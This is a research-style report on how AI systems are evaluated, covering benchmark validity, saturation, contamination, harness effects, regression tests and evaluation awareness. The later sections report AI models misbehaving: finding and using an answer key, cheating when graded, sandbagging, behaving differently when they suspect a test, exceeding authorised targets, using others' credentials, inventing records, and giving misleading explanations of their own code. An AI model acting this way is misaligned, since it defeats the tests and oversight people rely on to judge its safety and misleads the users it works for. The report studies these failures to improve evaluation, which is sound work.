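A fixed test gives every system the same questions, so no system scores higher because its examiner chose easier questions. If a program marks the answers, it applies the same rule to all of them, which removes the differences in leniency and attention that affect human raters. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) regard expert grading as the best form of human evaluation, but too slow and expensive to use continuously.

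The more often a fixed test is reused, the more expert time it saves. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with programs that check whether a model's change to the code works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviews per problem. If each review took an hour and 100 models later took the test, the reviews would amount to about 51 hours of expert work per model. Grading one model for GDPval took professionals roughly 2,000 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of fixed tests, because a computer can check code more easily than the reports and plans in GDPval.

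Fixed tests also make it possible to compare models over time. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 problems in August 2024, and the best model solved 80.9% in early 2026. A panel of people would struggle to provide such a comparison, since its members and their standards would probably change over 18 months.

### What validation has to show

These advantages matter little if the test measures the wrong thing. Validation starts with checking that the tasks represent the ability or risk people care about, which test designers call content validity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that experienced engineers could finish around 90% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour. The task descriptions are also clearer than those engineers usually get. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make simple code fixes, but weak evidence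 that it can design a large system.

Many kinds of work have no suitable test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to an official list of American jobs, counting a task as covered if at least five test questions resembled it. By that measure, the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor calls the results provisional, and leaving out saturated benchmarks and limiting the number in each field lowered the figures. Mercor also sells the expert labour that would fill the gaps.

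Even a well-chosen task can measure the wrong thing if a model finds another way to the answer, which is a problem of construct validity. FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics, marks only the final answer. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that when the benchmark's hardest level appeared, models had solved only three of its problems between them, all by relying on correct assumptions they had not justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote one of the problems, says that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts. A program that checks only the answer would miss both flaws, which an expert could notice by reading the working.

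A test also has to be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 of these problems, once through ChatGPT's website and once through Epoch's own software. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems each time, but only four of them were the same in both runs. With so few problems, a score of six out of 48 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 5% to 25%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

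Someone also has to check the answer key and the marking software, even when experts wrote them. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath and removed another 12, so 42% had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that five months earlier it had found faults affecting two of the hardest problems, and that one of these faults was in the marking software. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the June correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. A faulty test can therefore remain useful for choosing between models while understating what all of them can do, which is a serious problem if a developer uses the score to decide whether a model is dangerous.

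Finally, scores should predict how systems behave in use. To test this for a coding benchmark, a company could give its engineers ten models with different scores and count how many of each model's changes they accept over a month. If the engineers don't accept more changes from the higher-scoring models, the benchmark is a poor guide to useful work. This test takes a lot of engineers' time because they have to judge real work, and the relationship it finds may not last. A benchmark may predict usefulness while models improve by learning to program, then stop predicting it when they improve by memorising the benchmark.

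### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest score that models seem able to reach. If the scores are similarly close but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

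They measured saturation by comparing the best model's score, a, with the fifth-best model's, b. If the test has n questions, their estimate of the random error in the difference is

E = √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / √n]

and the saturation index is

index = exp(−((a − b) / E)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. For example, on a 400-question test with scores of 92% and 90%, E is about nine percentage points and the index is 0.95. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

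The count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks depends on how Akhtar and colleagues accounted for test size. The usual formula for random error divides by n, but they divided by its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. With the usual formula, the index in the example would be 0.38, which counts as moderate, and fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably have counted as highly saturated. When they checked this alternative, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The index also uses the best model's score as the ceiling, so it can give a high value to a stagnated benchmark on which every model does badly.

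Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, although a model has since scored nearly perfectly on the latest version under one set of conditions. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice did not help either. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index is calculated so that a larger test lowers it for any given pair of scores.

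Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In an analysis of several properties together, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone is still a poor guide to when a test needs replacing, because many benchmarks are highly saturated within two years.

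### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

FrontierMath shows how quickly experts' expectations can go out of date. Epoch released the first version in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Fields medalist Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might resist AI for several years. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending several weeks on research and condensing the result into one question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

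The best score on FrontierMath's hardest level was about 5% at launch. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no model had solved before. Epoch then declared the level saturated.

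The June correction changed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so these scores are not all on the same scale. If the original marking had rejected correct answers to all 19, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. Some of the jump from 38% to 88% may come from the correction. But most of the overall rise must be real, since GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected version only three months before Astra scored 97.6%.

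Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 41 Tier 4 problems as private. Astra's score is equivalent to 40 correct answers out of 41, and Fable 5's later score of 90.2% is equivalent to 37. A difference of three problems is too small to show which model is better at mathematics.

Saturation is good news when it means that models have mastered a useful task, but a saturated test of a dangerous ability can't show the full extent of that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Such a score is strong evidence that a model can do what is on the test, but it doesn't show how much more the model can do. A safety team that needs to know whether the next model is more dangerous has to find harder tasks.

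For mathematics, Epoch used problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof, so the test needs no answer key. No model could have seen a solution when the test began. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two.

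This removes two weaknesses of the older test but creates others. A published solution could end up in a later model's training data, so the test loses a question whenever someone solves it. Very hard questions also cannot distinguish between weaker models that all score zero. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, recommends questions so hard that a model three times as good would still fail them all. Such questions would keep a benchmark useful for longer, but a safety team that wants to see a dangerous ability developing also needs tasks that models are only beginning to solve.

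### When answers leak and the marking is wrong

Contamination can make a test look easier than it is. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, which AI developers also use for training. The model receives the existing code and a description of a fault in it, but not the programs that check its solution.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company then examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they reported. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

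One task was to change how a program reads information about code. The checking program required a function named "get_annotation", but the instructions didn't mention that name, so an engineer could solve the problem correctly and still fail by choosing another. If nobody could legitimately pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score on the benchmark would be 83.6%, only slightly above the record.

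OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original solutions or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one solution word for word.

The two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the original solution may know the arbitrary name that the checking program requires, and so pass where a model that understands the problem equally well but has never seen the solution will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the checks required but the task did not clearly ask for, and roughly when programmers had added it. OpenAI's tests don't measure how many points contamination added to any model's score, but they are a good reason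 not to treat further gains as evidence of better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty.

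If every faulty task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so some faulty tasks must be possible to pass. The engineers found that in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault was that the checks covered too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The earlier audit was less suited to finding this fault because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. A better audit would also include a random sample of tasks that models passed.

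### Too few hard tasks

A benchmark can become uninformative about the best models even when it has hundreds of questions and average scores are well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but its reviewers estimated that only 45 would take an engineer more than an hour. Once models can do nearly all the shorter tasks, differences in their scores depend mostly on those 45. A model that solves half of the hard tasks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on that part of the test. Reducing the margin to seven points would take about 180 hard tasks.

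METR's suite of software tasks has the same limitation in principle. If a model can complete almost all of the longest tasks, METR can conclude that the model's limit lies beyond them, but not how far. Running the model more times would reduce the random error on those tasks, but it wouldn't show what the model can do on longer ones.

Adding easy questions takes little work but doesn't help. Hard questions take more skill and time to write, and someone else has to check the answers. Test authors may also have to guess which tasks will be hard for the next model, since difficulty for people is only a rough guide.

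### One model, two scores

A test result depends on the questions, the model and the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its actions, called the harness. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, requires a model to learn how to act in unfamiliar game-like settings without instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" designed for OpenAI's models. The adapter keeps information about the model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

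Both scores are correct. The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can all use it. The adapter better shows what Astra can do with good support, which matters more when assessing a danger, since an attacker would also choose the best available software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, cautions that success in closed puzzles does not show that a model has general intelligence.

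In 2024, GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software around it (the harness). A test meant to compare models over time therefore needs a fixed harness as well as fixed questions. But a new model may score below its ability with an old harness, so an assessor who checks for dangerous abilities also has to spend time finding a better one.

### What upkeep requires

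Hidden questions are the usual protection against contamination. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version of Tier 4, but Epoch withheld the other 20. If access had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen. It solved 25% of those and 55% of the hidden ones, although Epoch did not consider the difference statistically significant. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising answers, but the test still saturates when models become good enough to work them out, as Astra's later score shows. Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice errors in the questions.

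Test authors can slow both problems by rotating questions. A developer that uses 200 questions for each of twelve releases a year and retires every question after three uses would need 800 new questions a year. If writing and checking each question takes five hours, the work takes 4,000 hours a year, or nearly three full-time people.

New questions make it harder to compare new models with old ones. A developer can keep some questions from the previous set as a common measure, or run the old models again. Epoch reran a selection of models after correcting FrontierMath. Rerunning takes little expert time, but it is possible only while the old models are available.

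The answers need regular expert audits, and AI can reduce this work too. Epoch had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search FrontierMath for mistakes before mathematicians reviewed them. By May, the screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Epoch eventually corrected or removed 42%. OpenAI's engineers similarly found more broken tasks than its agents did. AI screening saves time but may leave some faults for people to find, particularly if several models accept the same wrong answer.

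Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. For example, its creators might agree to add harder questions when the existing ones no longer distinguish the top five models, and to audit the answers whenever progress suddenly stops. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to keep quoting a score because it looks good.

### How many experts does a test need?

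The table estimates the expert time needed for some of this work, assuming one hour for each software review, three 40-hour weeks to write a Tier 4 problem, and one eight-hour day to deal with each faulty mathematics problem.

| Work | Amount | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Building SWE-bench Verified | 1,699 tasks, 3 reviews each | 5,100 |
| Auditing part of SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks, at least 6 reviews each | 830 or more |
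| Auditing part of SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks, 5 reviews each | 1,430 |
| Writing FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50 problems | 6,000 |
| Correcting FrontierMath | 147 faulty problems | 1,180 |

The estimates leave out managing and training reviewers, building the software, and settling disagreements. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, they suggest that building a demanding test takes about as much reviewing time as three or four people have in a year, and that an audit takes less than one person-year.

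If a test like Tier 4 had to be replaced every 14 months and audited for 1,200 hours every year, maintaining it would take about four full-time people indefinitely. Ten such tests in different fields would take about 42. Suppliers of expert raters already have far more people than that working, and several developers could share the tests.

The number of different people would have to be much larger. OpenAI used 93 developers for one benchmark, and Epoch needed more than 60 mathematicians for the first version of FrontierMath, because a specialist in number theory can't necessarily write or check a research problem in topology. Most would work for only a few weeks at a time. Someone would have to keep in touch with them between tests, pay enough to bring them back, and replace those who had started working for the AI developer being tested. Fixed tests take far fewer expert hours than having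 experts grade every model, but the experts have to remain available, and the most demanding tests need experts who are among the hardest to find.

### Tests that systems should keep passing

Capability tests measure how much a system can do, so they need harder tasks as systems improve. A regression test checks that a system can still do something it could do before, or that an old fault has not returned. Ideally, every new version passes. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a model that loses 20 points on a familiar benchmark after its developer changes the training data. The drop is a useful warning even if the benchmark is too easy to rank the best models.

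A saturated capability test can therefore still be used as a regression test. Other regression tests are written after an accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI can run the same test on every later model, and needs to, because a later model may fail even though Astra passed. OpenAI later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

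A fixed test also needs enough cases. If an old fault has returned in 1% of similar requests, a test with 20 prompts has only an 18% chance of triggering it. The cases must also stay out of the training data, or a model may learn to pass those prompts while still failing on similar ones. A developer can reduce this risk by changing the wording and keeping some cases hidden. The model must also behave in the test as it would in real use.

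Experts have much less to do for a regression test, since they don't have to make it harder for each new model. They write cases when someone discovers a new fault, confirm that the marking is right, and investigate when a system fails. Machines can safely do most of the rerunning of old cases, which leaves the experts more time to look for faults that no test covers yet.

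## Do fixed tests still work when a model can recognise them?

Leaving old cases to machines is safe only if a model behaves in the test as it does in real use. Even a new, correctly marked test that is far from saturated can give misleading results if the model acts differently once the test is over. Fresh questions address contamination and harder ones address saturation, but neither helps if the model recognises the new questions as a test too.

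Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it says so. It can distort results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Either error can be serious because, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains, AI companies use test results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs.

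### Three causes of a gap between tests and use

Training can make a model behave differently in tests than elsewhere, even if the model doesn't recognise the tests. If a developer rewards careful behaviour mainly in settings that resemble tests, the model may not learn to be careful in other settings. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven household and laboratory tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to mix a solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models chose the harmful action in 14% of runs when they only had to say what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed no measurable increase. Alt suggests that safety training may cover conversations far better than robot control, but the experiment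 could not test this.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 shows the same mechanism in reverse, with a model behaving worse when graded. Researchers trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks graded by a program, and it learned to cheat on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but complied when the researchers told it that its work would be graded and made the grader visible. Training could probably tie good behaviour to graded settings too.

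A model may also recognise a test while taking it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that some questions came from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues point out in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that the score then reflected skill at both research and exploiting the benchmark.

The third cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, people could instruct a model to do this, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. The article gives no measured rate. Measuring one would be difficult because a model may give the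 same wrong answer whether it is unable or unwilling to answer correctly. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some biological tests, thezvi worried about sandbagging in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but admitted that this was more a general worry than a conclusion from the scores.

### How often do models recognise tests?

The easiest way to measure how often models recognise tests is to count how often they write, in their reasoning or answer, that they may be in one. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

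The Claude figures in the table come from Anthropic's publications, as reported by Vishwarupe and colleagues. Forkast, a trade news site, reports the results of Apollo's tests of two OpenAI models. The figures for six models come from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026). They compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives Hsu and Arnesen's detailed results. The experimental training run was part of a study by OpenAI and Apollo.

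| Model and setting | Evidence | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Stated | about 9% |
| Claude, SWE-bench Verified | Internal | about 26% |
| Claude, a test of destructive coding | Internal | about 16% |
| Claude, real conversations | Internal | under 1% |
| Experimental OpenAI training run | Stated | 2%, rising to 20.6% |
| An unfinished GPT-5.5, Apollo's alignment test | Stated | 43% |
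| GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo's alignment test | Stated | 16% |
| Six models, test of respect for warnings | Stated | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same six models, similar real use | Stated | 4.6–23.5% |
| Alt's hazard tasks, single answers | Stated | 19% |
| Alt's hazard tasks, step-by-step robot control | Stated | 6% |

These rates come from different tests and counting methods, so they cannot be used to rank the models. The experimental run was meant to improve the model's abilities, with no attempt to teach it about tests, so awareness may grow as a by-product of ordinary progress. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

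Stated suspicion probably undercounts recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Some developers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning. Alt found no sign of suspicion in Claude Fable 5.2, but could read only summaries of its reasoning. Training may also make a model stop mentioning tests that it still recognises. The fall in stated suspicion from 43% to 16% between two of OpenAI's models could mean that the newer one recognised fewer tests, or that it mentioned them less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses stated awareness as a warning sign but cautions that its absence is not evidence that a model is unaware.

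Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. In the Codex records, their output described real work as a test in up to 23.5% of cases. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which nine models classified 1,000 transcripts and labelled too many of them as tests. A model that treats real work as a simulation may cause harm because it acts as if there were no consequences.

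### Does recognition change what models do?

In Alt's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs. The other two models with published weights also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This pattern is consistent with suspicion making models more careful, but the comparison does not establish that it does.

The models suspected a test more often when they gave single answers, and they were safer in those settings anyway. If suspicion had no effect, the study's overall rates of unsafe behaviour, 21% for single answers and 43% for step-by-step control, would still make the suspicious runs unsafe about 24% of the time, compared with about 29% for the rest. The settings therefore account for five points of difference, and DeepSeek's behaviour varied between settings much more than the average. An obvious hazard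 might also make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse.

Suspecting a test did not always make a model more cautious. In one run, DeepSeek wrote that it was probably in a simulated test, guessed that the tester wanted it to follow the instruction, and poured bleach into acid. Alt concludes that awareness of being tested did not appear to affect outcomes systematically.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. After OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 not to take covert actions, its rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The rate rose when the researchers suppressed the trained model's reasoning about being in a test and fell when they added such reasoning, so at least part of the improvement depended on awareness. Igor Ivanov, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a similar result from an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies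 a model). Weakening one internal signal of awareness caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, while weakening other signals or making random changes had much less effect.

Newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

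There is also good evidence that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts. It also cites later work by Knecht and colleagues, which found that stated awareness had a limited effect.

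Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry more about the opposite gap, where models behave better in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. Models that correctly guessed the aim succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning itself for an attack.

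In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) also found that a model's refusal rate varied with what it wrote about being tested. They sent each of 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B 500 times. The model refused 35% of the time when it mentioned no test, 43% when it wrote that its abilities were being tested, and 80% when it wrote that its safety was being tested. The researchers chose requests that often provoked such remarks, and different requests provoked different ones, so the figures do not show how much of the difference the remarks caused.

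Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured awareness in several ways across 37 models with published weights. Only one of the 15 correlations between their measures was statistically significant. They distinguish at least three weakly related things:

- the trace that a test leaves in a model's internal activity;
- the model's ability to say whether a conversation is a test, which often depends on the format;
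- how easily rewording changes that judgement.

A single "awareness score" could therefore be low for a model whose behaviour changes a lot in tests. The largest of the 37 models had 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may show a different pattern.

### Which safety claims survive?

Vishwarupe and colleagues ask what a developer can still claim when it knows that a gap exists, whatever the cause. They define the evaluation differential as

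gap = rate in tests − rate in real use

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer wants to claim that it schemes in fewer than 10% of real ones. If other evidence indicates that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use than in tests, the real rate is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result seems to support it.

Whether a claim survives depends on its form:

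- "The model can do this" survives as a statement about what the model did in the test.
- "The model does this no more often in use than in the test" survives if there is good evidence that the test makes the behaviour more likely.
- "The model does this 5% of the time" becomes a range, or a bound in one direction if the direction of the gap is known.
- "The model does this less than 10% of the time" has to be withdrawn if the gap is large enough to push the real rate over the limit.

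If nobody can make a fair comparison with real use, the claim remains undetermined. That may be unavoidable when a task exists only as a test.

This makes success on a test of dangerous abilities more informative than failure. A model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, while a model that fails might have done so on purpose. On a test of good behaviour, a pass is less informative than a failure. GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases in the test that OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face attack. That result would not support a claim that the rate in real use is below 5% if the rate were more than five percentage points higher outside the test.

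More test runs would not solve this. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove it with two hypothetical models. One always shows a certain behaviour in tests and never in use, while the other shows it half the time in both. The two models have the same average score over an equal mix of tests and use. Even 3,000 test cases without a failure rule out a failure rate of 0.1% only under test conditions.

One limit of the framework is that its creators applied it to published incidents and made no new measurements. Another is that someone has to decide what counts as real use. The creators warn that a developer who decides this alone may end up approving whatever it already planned to do.

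### Realism and variation

Making tests more realistic can make them harder to recognise, but models may still detect them. Alt found that models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so each hazardous task now follows one or two ordinary ones. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even when OpenAI replays real conversations, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal the test.

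A developer can use a fixed procedure to check how realistic its tests are. The developers of Beam compare how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. When the rates differ, people have to find out what looked artificial and rebuild the scenario. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also ask people to sort test cases from real ones without knowing which are which. If people can't tell them apart, that is encouraging, but a model may still notice something they missed.

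Unannounced variation can also be partly automated, with a program that rewords a question or changes its format on every run. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments, the mildest rewording made 13 of 36 models significantly worse at judging whether their developers were overseeing them. But a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could still separate the two situations almost perfectly, so the rewording had changed the models' answers without removing the distinction inside them.

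Changing the situation itself takes more invention. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing time to alter tasks, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI checks such findings and turns some into fixed tests. The agents reduce the work of finding cases, but people still have to decide whether a finding is a real fault and look for kinds of failure the agents did not explore. Vishwarupe and colleagues think auditors will need to keep changing their methods, because developers can train models against any method that stays the same.

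### Real records and model internals

Tests built from records of real use avoid an artificial setting. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in deployment and says that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A test that gives an inaccurate estimate of the size of a risk can therefore still help a developer choose the safer of two models.

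Comparing a test with real records can become routine, but people have to do much of the judging. To measure the gap between them to within about seven percentage points when rates are near 50%, reviewers would need to judge roughly 400 test cases and 400 comparable real ones. At ten minutes each, that takes 133 hours per release. Twelve releases would take 1,600 hours, slightly more than the 1,500 hours a year one full-time reviewer can spend judging. An AI judge could reduce this work, provided it graded both sets equally well.

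Real records are much less useful for rare disasters, which may not appear in any sample, and for dangerous acts that safeguards prevent. Monitors also miss some misbehaviour. A new model has no records from real use before its release unless the developer has used it internally.

Examining a model's internals can reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. The classifiers separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could make this a standard check, and could also rerun its safety tests with the signals of awareness weakened, as Anthropic did.

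Interpreting the results still takes specialists. Zhuang and Aranguri found that changing the strength of a model's internal signal of test awareness also changed its mix of remarks about ability and safety, and the two kinds of remark went with very different refusal rates. They cite other work in which unrelated changes reduced awareness as much as changes designed to do so. A developer that reports a 50% reduction in awareness may therefore not have reduced the part that affects the model's behaviour, and outsiders cannot check this without access to the model's internals. Anthropic says it will keep using other lines of argument alongside more realistic tests.

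### Can a model behave differently for a human assessor?

A model may also recognise when a human assessor is testing it, for example by asking about bombs or trying to provoke it into deceiving her, even if she has just invented the questions. Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average, but only 13.2% when told in the request that a grader would assess the response. Knowing that a person is watching could have a similar effect. The effect may not be specific to being watched, though, because telling models that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more, to 12.2%.

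A model's explanations of its own work can also mislead people. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A second, slower reading showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the model's explanations differed from those in its code.

A human assessor has an advantage over a fixed test because she can follow up a strange answer by opening the code, changing the task or asking for records of similar work. A model can recognise her at least as easily as it can a benchmark, but it is less likely to have trained on her next question. She can also read records of work the model did before she arrived. Her presence cannot have influenced that work, although the model may have known about the company's own monitoring.

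## What can certification establish without continuing human review?

An assessor who follows up a model's strange answer may have to repeat the work for the next model. Supporters of certification hope to avoid this by having experts examine a product once, so that buyers and regulators can rely on their verdict for years. Aircraft, boilers and cars are certified this way, and their history helps show when a fixed test can support a certificate.

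### When a certificate can last

A test result remains good evidence for years only if the product stays the same, engineers know how it can fail, and it can't adapt to the test.

A fixed test comes close to certifying a steam boiler without continuing human review. An inspector fills a new boiler with water and raises the pressure well above its working level. The steel responds to pressure in the test as it would in ordinary use, so a boiler that holds is probably strong enough. Engineers also know from more than a century of accidents what to look for, such as cracks, corrosion and stuck safety valves. But boilers corrode with use, so inspectors typically return every year.

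Regulators issue a type certificate for an aircraft's design, and this certificate usually has no expiry date. Each aircraft built to that design still needs its own airworthiness certificate and regular checks. When a new fault appears in service, the regulator can order every owner to fix it.

Changes to a certified design also need approval, and a regulator can misjudge them, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the aircraft in 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967, and left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. One faulty sensor could cause the new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Decades of safe flying by older 737s were poor evidence that an aircraft with that software would be safe.

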